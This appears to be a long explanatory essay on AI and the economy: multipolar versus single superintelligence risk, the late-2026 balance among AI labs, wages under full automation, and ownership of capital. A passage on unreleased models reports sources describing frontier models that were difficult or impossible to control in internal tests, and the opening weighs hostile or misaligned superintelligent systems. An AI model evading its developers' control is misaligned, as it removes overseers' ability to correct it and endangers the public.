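Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would probably be safer with many superintelligent AI systems than with one. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and that minority may be able to protect people by forming coalitions, as small countries do.

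If each of ten systems independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With fifty systems, it is over 99%. But independence is doubtful, because developers use similar training methods and copy one another, so a mistake at one company could easily turn up at all of them. In the extreme case, either all fifty systems are aligned or none are, and the chance that at least one is aligned is still 10%.

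The opposing argument is that a world with wide access to superintelligence cannot stay stable. Earlier balances of power lasted partly because new weapons took years to develop and few people could build them. A superintelligence could invent new weapons quickly and could also design a stronger AI. Suppose a thousand people or organisations each have a superintelligence, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of launching an attack that nobody can stop. The chance of at least one such attack in the first year is 63%, compared with 1% if there are only ten holders.

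Adding more AI systems makes it more likely that at least one will be aligned with humanity, but also that at least one will be hostile and dangerous. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether defence is easier than attack. If it is, a few aligned systems could protect everyone. If attack is much easier, a single hostile system or reckless owner could cause a disaster. Governments could try to prevent attacks by monitoring every computer and workshop capable of producing highly destructive weapons, but whoever ran the monitoring would hold much of the power that wide access was meant to spread. Several governments could share the job, as the US and China do in Plan A.

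The two sides are partly arguing about different scenarios. If ten governments each controlled a superintelligent system, the outcome would be multipolar, yet almost nobody would have access to such a system. A few holders could watch and deter each other far more easily than millions could. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still accept that a long conflict among AI systems might kill human bystanders, and that a single gamble on one AI could be safer. With a 1% annual risk of a ruinous war, the chance of avoiding one drops below 10% after about 230 years, which is worse than the gamble in their example. A multipolar world would need to reduce that risk over time to be safer in the long run.

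Several people or governments could share control of a singleton. Forethought tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, under temporary rules that the members must renegotiate after some years. If one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. This arrangement could avoid both war between rival systems and rule by one person. But the members would have to keep real control of the AI, and countries outside the coalition would have little say.

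### The balance of power in late 2026

No company has a large lead among publicly available models. Hong puts Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google is not far behind. Its Gemini 4 Argon matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the same index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

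The leader also varies by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but also find it weak at software engineering. Since AI research is largely software work, the company with the best overall score may not be the one best placed to speed up its own research.

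Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes each open model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are similar, including a lag of about 4.4 months in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which measures the length of the tasks that models can handle. (Mozilla campaigns for open software.)

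Open models lag further behind in the skills that would matter most in an attack, trailing by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If open models were the only competition, a leader that could prepare a decisive cyberattack in weeks would have ample time to do so, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's arithmetic. The near tie among closed models is therefore better protection against such an attack than open models are.

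So far there is little sign that the gap is widening. Several major open models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release, according to Raschka, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. However, a steady lag is only mildly reassuring, because the same lag leaves a follower further behind when capability grows faster. If AI capability doubled once a year, on whatever scale one uses, a three-month lag would leave the follower about 16% below the leader. If it doubled every month, the same lag would leave the leader eight times as capable as the follower.

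All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. People familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). An unreleased version of Claude was behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The public tie could therefore hide a large lead for one of the two companies, or a growing gap between both of them and everyone else.

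Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would stop competitors from training on the models' answers, which is one of the main ways they now narrow the gap. It could also concentrate power, even though the motive is safety rather than ambition. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills's sources describe models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, so a company with the strongest model may not fully control it.

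Computing power is also concentrated. Three American companies control most of it, and TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. A rival that downloads an excellent open model but has a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many AI workers. But the chip supply chain limits what any one country can do alone. TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan and ASML builds its chipmaking machines in the Netherlands, so an American project that tried to dominate the world would need both companies to keep supplying it, at least until America could make the same chips and machines itself.

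## What would people earn if AI could do all work?

Most households live on pay. Whoever controls the best AI, these households will want to know what an hour of their work is worth once a machine can do it too. Economists usually begin with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital (machines, buildings, computers and software) can replace labour.

### The elasticity of substitution

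The standard production function is

Y = (aK^r + (1−a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital, and r determines how well capital substitutes for labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−r). If every worker and machine earns what it adds to output, the ratio of capital income to labour income is (a/(1−a))(K/L)^r.

When r is negative, the elasticity is below one and economists call capital and labour complements. Adding capital then lowers its value so quickly that capital owners, as a group, receive a smaller share of income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell's December 2025 essay with Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates this with hammers, since a third hammer adds little when a person has only two hands. When r is positive, the elasticity is above one, capital and labour are substitutes, and adding capital raises its share.

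Suppose an economy produces $90,000 per worker and capital receives a third of it, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5. Capital per worker then rises tenfold, and nothing else changes. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.05 and capital's share to about 5%. If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5, so the ratio rises to 1.58 and capital's share to about 61%.

| Elasticity | Output per worker | Pay per worker | Capital income per worker | Capital share |
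|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | 33% |
| 0.5 | $129,000 | $122,000 | $6,000 | 5% |
| 1 | $194,000 | $129,000 | $65,000 | 33% |
| 2 | $266,000 | $103,000 | $163,000 | 61% |
| Perfect substitutes | $360,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 | 83% |

If the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 2, pay rises by 72% even though labour's share of income drops from 67% to 39%. Workers gain nothing from the new machines only if the machines are perfect substitutes for them.

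### Capital and labour so far

Capital and labour have mostly been complements. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital does not easily replace labour. This result is very robust, at least for the United States. In data on firms and industries, the return on extra equipment also falls quickly. Among technologically advanced countries, capital's share of income tends to be smaller in those with more capital per worker. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes most sense if labour is the scarce input.

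The economist Thomas Piketty disagrees, arguing in his 2013 book on inequality that capital and labour are substitutes. In the mid-20th century, Britain and France had unusually little capital relative to output, and capital's share of income dipped. If capital and labour were complements, that scarcity should have raised capital's share. Trammell replies that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time, and that the pattern reverses after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and prices.

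Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries combined. The American figure is reliably below one, but the margin of error on the other includes one. At 0.92, a tenfold increase in capital would lower capital's share of income only from 33% to 29%.

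Capital accumulation should therefore have raised labour's share slightly, but in the United States the share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to Autor and Kausik. Fortune (2026) reports a figure of 52.8% for this year's second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. One explanation is that automation increases a, the weight on capital, by giving machines tasks that people used to do. Other explanations are growing market power and weaker unions. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune that the relevant productivity gains largely predate the AI boom, so AI is probably not the main cause so far.

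Autor and Kausik find that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output enough to more than offset workers' smaller share of it. They estimate that a further 1% fall in the share would raise pay by 2.4%. But their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could reverse the result. The argument also assumes competitive markets, and pay falls if firms take a larger share by using market power.

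### The last tasks

Past estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them. Trammell argues that full automation would make capital and labour substitutes, because robots would stay useful as their numbers grew. The economist Anton Korinek, in the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold, after which they would collapse.

In a simple model of how this could happen, an economy has 100 workers and 900 machines. Workers can do any task, machines can do only the automated ones, and both work at the same speed. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. Wages start at 1.

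| Tasks machines can do | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 360 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 692 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 900 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 1,000 | 1.0 | 10% |

At first, automation frees people to concentrate on the tasks only they can do, and the growing supply of everything else makes those tasks more valuable. Once about 70% of tasks are automated, too many workers compete for the remaining ones, and at 90% a worker is worth exactly as much as one more machine.

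The last 10% of tasks matters even more in a richer economy. With 900,000 machines and a tenth of tasks still done only by people, pay would be 98 and labour would receive 99% of income. If machines could then do the remaining tasks too, output would rise about ninetyfold but pay would fall back to 1. AGI without good robots could therefore be excellent for people who do physical work, at least until displaced office workers started competing with them.

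The last tasks could take a long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns each task from data generated by doing it. If tasks are strong enough complements, machines eventually take over nearly all of them, but people's share of tasks shrinks following a power law when the capital stock is fixed. For illustration, a share that halves whenever the elapsed time doubles would fall from 10% after ten years to 1% after a hundred. Pay in the model rises at first and then stagnates, even in a version where capital accumulates and growth becomes explosive.

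In the same model, pay can grow without limit if tasks can easily substitute for one another. Machines then mainly do the tasks for which they have plenty of data, and never take over the rest. This is the opposite of the usual intuition that workers are safest when their tasks are essential. In the model, when machines do an essential task badly, production shifts toward that task and generates the data needed to automate it.

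### Pay set by the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn once computing power can do every kind of work, including physical work through robots. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. If the amount of bottleneck work is fixed, the economy can keep growing only if the price of that work rises without limit. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, and the price of that work stays below some limit. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

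As computing power grows, firms automate all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold everything else back. Leaving aside supplementary work that people still do, output then becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate the human workforce, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before AGI, workers and machines made each other more productive. In this formula they just add up.

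Workers earn the value of the computing they save. Suppose the computing needed to do an accountant's work for a year could otherwise produce $80,000 of goods. Competition among employers pushes the accountant's pay up to $80,000, and no firm will pay more. Supplementary work pays less than it would cost to automate, since firms would otherwise automate it.

Better AI software doesn't necessarily push pay towards zero. If AI becomes twice as efficient at every task, a unit of computing becomes worth twice as much, so an accountant who earned $80,000 still earns $80,000. But if the improvement is only in accounting, accountants' pay falls by about half.

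Labour's share of income still goes to zero. If 100 million workers earn $80,000 each, total pay is $8 trillion however large the economy becomes. Labour's share is 50% when income from computing is also $8 trillion and 1% when it is $792 trillion.

That could take decades. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers combined. On those figures, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of all those computers. The world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace it would take another 44 to 62 years to match the brains. But operations per second are a crude way to compare brains with computers, and computing power could grow faster.

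For capital to take nearly all income, machines must also be able to multiply without human help. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a later essay by Trammell, gives a simple model of this. A fraction s of robots build robots, each making A new ones a year, and a fraction δ of all robots wear out each year. The stock grows only if sA is greater than δ. For example, if a robot can build half a robot a year and 10% wear out, a fifth of robots must build robots just to keep the stock constant. If two fifths do, the stock grows by 10% a year and soon far exceeds the human workforce.

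Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way. They would earn their old wages. If their work had been worth less than that in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output, and in a competitive economy someone would take advantage of that gain. So workers' total pay in the AGI economy must be at least as high as it was before AGI.

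Individual workers can still lose. If computing power is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If it is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, a worker with a rare skill earns a large premium until the software arrives, then loses that premium at once.

### Could pay fall below subsistence?

Restrepo's zone without AGI would need land and energy as well as workers. He accepts that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Barnett (2025) bases his pessimistic case on that competition in an Epoch AI article, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*.

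Barnett's production function is Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where A is technology, L is labour, K is capital, W is land or any other resource that investment cannot increase, and the exponents add up to one. AGI systems count as extra labour. If the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and labour and capital each grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, pay falls by half, because 1,000^−0.1 is about 0.5. Technology only has to double to make up the loss, which seems modest for an economy with a thousand times as many workers.

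Wages do much worse relative to the price of land. In this formula the ratio of a wage to the rent on an acre is (a/c)(W/L), which doesn't depend on technology. If the workforce grows a thousandfold, a wage can rent only a thousandth as much land. If one acre can either grow food for a family or power AI systems that do the work of fifty people, the owner of the AI can usually outbid the family. New ways of growing food on much less land would help if they improve fast enough.

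Barnett thinks pay could fall in the short run because AGI systems multiply faster than railways and factories, though new technology might well offset this. It cannot do so forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional AGI worker pushes pay down. In the past, starvation reduced the number of workers when wages fell below subsistence, so wages could not stay that low for long. AGI workers need only energy and hardware, so they could keep multiplying after human pay had fallen below the cost of food.

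People who argue that wages would stay high often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that people gain from specialising and trading even with someone who is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't guarantee any particular wage, so a person can gain from trade and still earn too little to eat.

In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Wages don't fall that far in Restrepo's model, mainly because its only scarce inputs are computing and human skill. The two therefore disagree about whether the resources people need will become scarcer as machines multiply. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of energy and land. That seems plausible for a few decades but much less certain over centuries, so Barnett's 20-year figure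 looks high.

Neither result shows how well people would live, because they could also have income other than wages. Restrepo shows that wages and land rents together would rise even if land were scarce, so a worker who owned land could gain more in rent than they lost in pay. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become vastly better off through other income. Their argument depends on who owns the capital. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automation.

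### Work that people want people to do

Some customers will want a person even when a machine does the job equally well. People already pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch better chess programs. Forethought shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep labour's share high. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is machine-made goods and L is human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But the supply of human services stays fixed, while machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing. With one unit of human services per person, labour receives 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten.

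Forethought's essay nevertheless concludes that labour's share will probably fall towards zero. The formula treats all machine-made goods as a single product, but in practice companies respond to a glut by inventing new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers, but companies went on to invent cars and smartphones. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as rivals developed new drinks.

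Human services also take up customers' time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a human driver even if the ride is free, and concerts have to compete for their audience's time with whatever entertainment AI invents. Beaches and minerals will stay scarce too, so they could absorb spending that might otherwise go to performers. In the US, mining makes up 1.2% of GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%.

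These objections seem strong enough to rule out a labour share of 99%, but people could earn a good living from a very small share of a much larger economy. The distribution of that pay would be a bigger problem. Forethought notes that labour's share might stay high only because a few top entertainers earn so much, which would do little for everyone else.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is beyond imitation. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and never tires, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. If the patient would refuse the AI no matter how much computing it used, Restrepo's ceiling on pay would not apply to that service. Governments could protect pay in a similar way by requiring doctors or judges to be human. But if the protected task were a bottleneck, the rule would hold back more growth every year, so pressure to repeal it would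 rise along with the pay.

### Agent World and Tool World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, RAND, 2025) simulates an economy from 2025 to 2045 with and without AI that can replace workers. In "Tool World", AI only makes human researchers more productive, which improves technology. In "Agent World", AI systems also work independently, each doing the job of one to ten people, and firms can add more of them by buying computing power. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how much computing power an agent needs.

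Growth averages 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's output is on average 3.55 times Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average. The median growth rate in Agent World is 4.6%, in line with the 4–5% that Moll and Imas suggest as a baseline. At the median rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's.

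Sytsma's production function can be used to calculate pay, although Sytsma does not model who receives the income. Capital receives 35% of output and labour 65%, with AI agents counted as labour. If agents did as much work as people, human workers would earn half of that 65% and the agents' owners would presumably get the other half. Doubling the workforce this way, with the same equipment and technology, raises output by 57% and cuts human pay by 22%. Pay recovers as firms build more equipment and AI researchers improve technology.

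By 2045, people earn more in Agent World than in Tool World only if output has grown by a larger factor than the effective workforce. At 3.55 times Tool World's output, pay is equal in the two worlds if agents do 2.55 times as much work as people. Human labour's share would then be 18% in Agent World, compared with 65% in Tool World. Some runs have fewer than one agent for every ten people, and others have thousands of agents per person. With thousands of agents per person, output would have to be thousands of times Tool World's for pay to be equal.

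The timing could also be bad for workers. Agent World's growth advantage is small while AI does less than a quarter of research, but reaches at least 25 percentage points a year by 2045 in runs where AI does at least 90% of it. Even in those runs, technology growth falls below its initial rate around 2040 because new ideas get harder to find, and it recovers only after 2042. Agents could therefore compete with people for jobs for years before AI research raised productivity enough to lift pay. Sytsma's model leaves out scarce land and customers who prefer human service, so it cannot show whether Restrepo or Barnett is right about the long run.

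## Who would own a fully automated economy?

Wages may be enough to live on even if they are a small share of a vast economy's income, but the rest goes to whoever owns the machines. If capital earns nearly all income and courts keep enforcing property rights, the distribution of income follows the distribution of wealth, which has always been much more unequal than that of income.

In "Capital in the 22nd Century", Trammell and Patel argue that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything in a fully automated economy would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. Piketty claimed that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn better returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered its return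 and raised wages, but that full automation would remove this limit on inequality.

### An unequal start

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average amount. If a quarter of the population owned everything in equal parts and the rest owned nothing, the Gini would be 0.75. Trammell and Patel give the same figure for wealth in the United States, compared with 0.42 for income before redistribution. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

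If everyone's wealth were invested in the same index fund, a capital share near 100% would push the income Gini up to about 0.75, above the highest on record for any country (0.63, for South Africa in 2014). But poorer people hold the kinds of wealth that would gain least from automation.

Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and most of it is their own homes. A cheap house doesn't help produce robots, chips or energy. Most of its value comes from the building, which wears out, and from being near other people. The land is usually a small part of the value. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The owners would still have somewhere to live, but almost no claim on the growth elsewhere.

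Shares in companies are a much better claim. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of household-held public shares. The next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%. These figures give a Gini of 0.90 even if everyone within each group owns the same amount, so the true figure is probably higher. Ownership of start-ups is even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel give a Gini of 0.95 as an example of where income inequality might settle if, from then on, everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

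### How equal fortunes drift apart

People do not all save at the same rate. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn 20% a year. The first reinvests 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 18% a year. The second reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 10%. After 50 years the first family has $3.9 billion and the second has $117 million, a ratio of about 33 to one. In the first year the second family spends $100,000 and the first spends only $20,000. From about year 23 the first family spends more, while still reinvesting 90% of its income.

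High returns make differences in saving matter more, as the table shows for the same two families.

| Annual return | Wealth multiplies by (90% reinvested) | Wealth multiplies by (50% reinvested) | Ratio after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 74 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 3,927 | 117 | 33 |

Rich people have tended to save more than poor people. Trammell and Patel don't need to explain why, because anyone who persistently saves more, for whatever reason, will end up among the rich.

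Larger fortunes may also earn better returns. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and thought this was because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments. If two equally rich families both reinvest 90% of their income, but one earns 22% a year and the other 20%, the first will be about twice as rich as the second after 50 years and 20 times as rich after 200. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue in *Uneven Growth* (2022) that automation has already widened inequality by raising returns to wealth while pay at the bottom stagnated.

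AI could also equalize investment returns. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander sets out the argument that everyone will have about equally good AI investment advice, so every fortune will grow at the same rate and today's inequality will persist. Trammell and Patel agree that human investing talent will stop mattering, but they expect access to investments to remain unequal.

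Much of a successful company's growth comes before it sells shares to the public, when only its founders, early employees and private investors can profit. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Their share has grown partly because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess and that the firm would rather keep secret. Only large investors can afford to investigate such a firm. If a few people came to own nearly everything, firms would have even less reason to go public, since ordinary savers would have so little money to invest.

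Founding a company is also how some people without inherited wealth get rich. That route closes if AI systems become the entrepreneurs, because the profits go to the systems' owners. But anyone can invest in AI today, as Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, by buying shares in Google or getting an indirect stake in OpenAI and Anthropic through Microsoft and Amazon. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could make private firms easier to value and small savings easier to pool, but they doubt that this would close the gap entirely. It seems even less likely that the poor would ever earn more than the rich.

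### Heirs, trusts and gambles

Young people today usually acquire capital by saving some of their pay. Without wages, they would have only what others gave them. A person's wealth would depend on how much their parents had per child and how much of it they passed on, while the skills and habits that parents teach would no longer affect it. If parents lived to 100 and gave nothing away early, their children might be poor until their seventies and then suddenly very rich.

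Family fortunes have often shrunk because an heir spent them. In an automated economy, an heir who spent 90% of the fortune would leave the family with a tenth of its former share of the world's wealth, and no later generation could earn the rest back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the rich to limit what their descendants can spend, perhaps through family trusts or AI managers that follow fixed instructions. Charitable foundations could also keep growing. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but one that spent only the minimum and earned a 20% return would still grow about a thousandfold in 50 years.

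Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the capital. The Kelly rule is a formula for choosing how much to bet so as to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which amounts to maximising long-run growth. Suppose an investment has an even chance each year of doubling or halving the money put into it. An investor who puts in everything gains 25% a year on average. But a typical run has equal numbers of good and bad years, and each halving cancels a doubling, so after 50 years a typical investor has only the starting sum. A few very lucky investors raise the average to about 70,000 times the starting sum. Under the Kelly rule, the investor would put in half their wealth each year and keep the rest in cash. Their wealth would then rise by 50% in a good year and fall by 25% in a bad one, and in a typical run it would grow 19-fold over 50 years.

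Trammell and Patel apply a mathematical result about the Kelly rule. If everyone saves at the same rate and can choose from the same investments, people who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. But this can take a very long time, and a lucky gambler may stay ahead for generations. Trammell and Patel advise readers who are not already among the richest to take unusually large risks if they care about their future share. These readers are likely to go bust, but nothing else offers them a chance of catching up.

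### Countries that start poor

For about 75 years the world's poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers who produced little because they lacked modern equipment and methods. These countries could import both and grow quickly without inventing anything. Full automation would remove this advantage, because a robot factory produces about as much in one country as in another, however many underemployed people live nearby.

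Countries' incomes would then stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. If one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000, and both save and earn returns at the same rates, the first remains 20 times as rich. Foreign companies might well build factories in the poorer country, but the profits would go to their owners abroad.

Natural resources could help some countries. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil, not their workers. However, natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of that share rising soon. If the poorer half of humanity owned every mine, oilfield and acre of farmland on Earth and had no other income, its average income would be a tenth of the world average. But foreigners own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.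 Natural resources' share of income could eventually become very large if solar panels and robot factories covered the planet. Barnett's worry about wages is based on the same land shortage.

### When a foreign company owns the AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that imports its AI, as Britain might from an American company. It simulates 2,000 people who work, save and hold shares over 600 periods. The foreign company charges more for its service than it spends on computing and labour, and the difference, about 13% of national output, leaves the country each period as a licence fee. If nobody taxes the fee, the company uses it to buy the country's shares and ends up owning about 70% of the capital stock.

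Over time, an investor's share of the capital approaches its share of new purchases. If residents buy, say, $6 of new shares for every $13 the company buys, the company eventually owns 13/19 of the total, or 68%. A large initial stake does not guarantee a large share in the long run. In a version of the simulation without the licence fee, foreigners begin with 60% of the capital, but domestic savers and the state buy them out, and the foreign share falls below 5% by about period 170.

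The 70% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the country doesn't trade goods, which means the company can spend its fees only on the country's assets. If the company instead takes all its fees home as goods, it ends up owning none of the capital. The country still loses, because it invests less at home and its output falls to roughly 70–75% of the closed-economy level. The 70% figure is therefore one end of a range, and Wossnig considers an even split between assets and goods realistic, based on how foreign investors usually use their profits.

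The foreign share could be higher. If the company's pricing power grows as the country automates, the surplus roughly doubles and foreign ownership reaches 82%, still without trade. If AI takes over a growing share of all production, foreign ownership reaches 95–99%. Wossnig assumed the size of the surplus rather than estimating it. A surplus this large requires customers to have few alternatives, which would be hard to sustain if free models stayed only a few months behind the leading models.

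If the AI's owners live in the country, they get the surplus and the wealth Gini is 0.60, compared with 0.54 if they live abroad. So a country can look more equal because the biggest winners live elsewhere. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, add that capital owned by independent AI systems would affect inequality among residents exactly as foreign-owned capital would.

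### Models, machines and workers' savings

Growiec and colleagues disagree with Wossnig about which part of the AI industry would be worth owning. Companies can copy software almost instantly, but they have to build hardware such as computers and robots. If software and hardware need each other, hardware becomes the scarce part, and in the model of Growiec and colleagues its share of income rises towards 100%. Wossnig instead assumes that anyone can buy similar hardware, so competition drives down its return, while the trained model and the brand command a premium. Trammell and Patel's history favours hardware. The people who built railways captured little of the growth that railways made possible, and most of it went to those who traded the goods that railways carried.

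Workers could buy some of this capital while they still had wages, and for a time further automation would depend on their savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and AI income alone can pay for further automation. Suppose output is $100, of which capital and AI earn $50, and their owners save 40% of that income, or $20. If the next stage of automation costs $25, workers' savings must supply the other $5. Now suppose automation cuts output to $98 but raises the income of capital and AI to $65. Their owners then save $26, which is enough to cover a $25 stage without workers' savings, even though the economy has shrunk.

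The investors in the model expect wages to fall, so they begin to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. If real investors did the same, workers who wanted to buy a stake might have less time than they would expect from the fall in wages.

Ownership may also affect how much there is to share. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two long-run outcomes. Household consumption and the capital stock both end up lower than without automation when a narrow group owns the profits of automation, low-skilled workers are badly exposed, and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete. Both end up higher when ownership is broader, productivity gains are stronger, and obsolescence is slower. Because the two cases differ in several ways, ownership alone may not explain the difference. Bayraktar places today's American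 economy near the boundary between them.

### Would capital's share stop short of 100%?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. People stop adding to the capital stock once the return no longer covers depreciation plus the reward they want for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year because fast progress makes it obsolete. If savers also want 3%, capital must earn 33% a year before they will add more. For capital to grow without limit, its return would have to stay at or above that level forever, however much capital already existed.

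The standard production function shows where accumulation would stop. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 2, and the return before depreciation falls towards 25% as capital becomes very abundant. With a 33% hurdle, saving stops adding to the capital stock when capital's share of income reaches 25/33, or 76%. Workers would keep the other 24%, and some could save enough of it to acquire capital. Inequality would still be high, but poor families would have a way to become richer that they lose in Trammell and Patel's scenario.

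Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than the 33% suggests, because machines often become obsolete when newer ones offer the same performance for less. Suppose a machine costs $100 and adds $25 of output a year, which is too little to clear the hurdle. If prices fall by 25% a year, an equally good machine costs $75 next year and earns 33%, then costs $56 the year after and earns 44%. The price cuts that raise the hurdle can therefore also help capital clear it, if the extra output keeps its value. Albrecht fairly replies that buyers might care much less about the trillionth chip than about the first.

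A shortage of land or energy could stop accumulation too, and would shift income to the owners of those resources. Returns could also fall for other reasons. The high-capital economy in Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, has higher wages and a lower interest rate. If returns settled at 5% instead of 20%, the two families in the saving example would end up 2.6 times apart after 50 years, not 33 times. The case for extreme inequality therefore needs high returns to last for generations, which nobody has shown. (Albrecht also argues that taxing capital during the transition would lower wages.)

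### Would the owners be human?

Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, counts eight premises behind Trammell and Patel's conclusion and describes four of them as unstated:

- Humans survive and thrive.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- Humans keep control of their decisions and invest sensibly, although AI systems far outthink them.
- Everyone respects private property without limit, even when one person owns a galaxy.

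Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows if all eight assumptions hold, and calls this "basic math". But he argues that such a world is implausible, and that anyone who worries about how people divide the capital is neglecting the bigger danger that people lose it.

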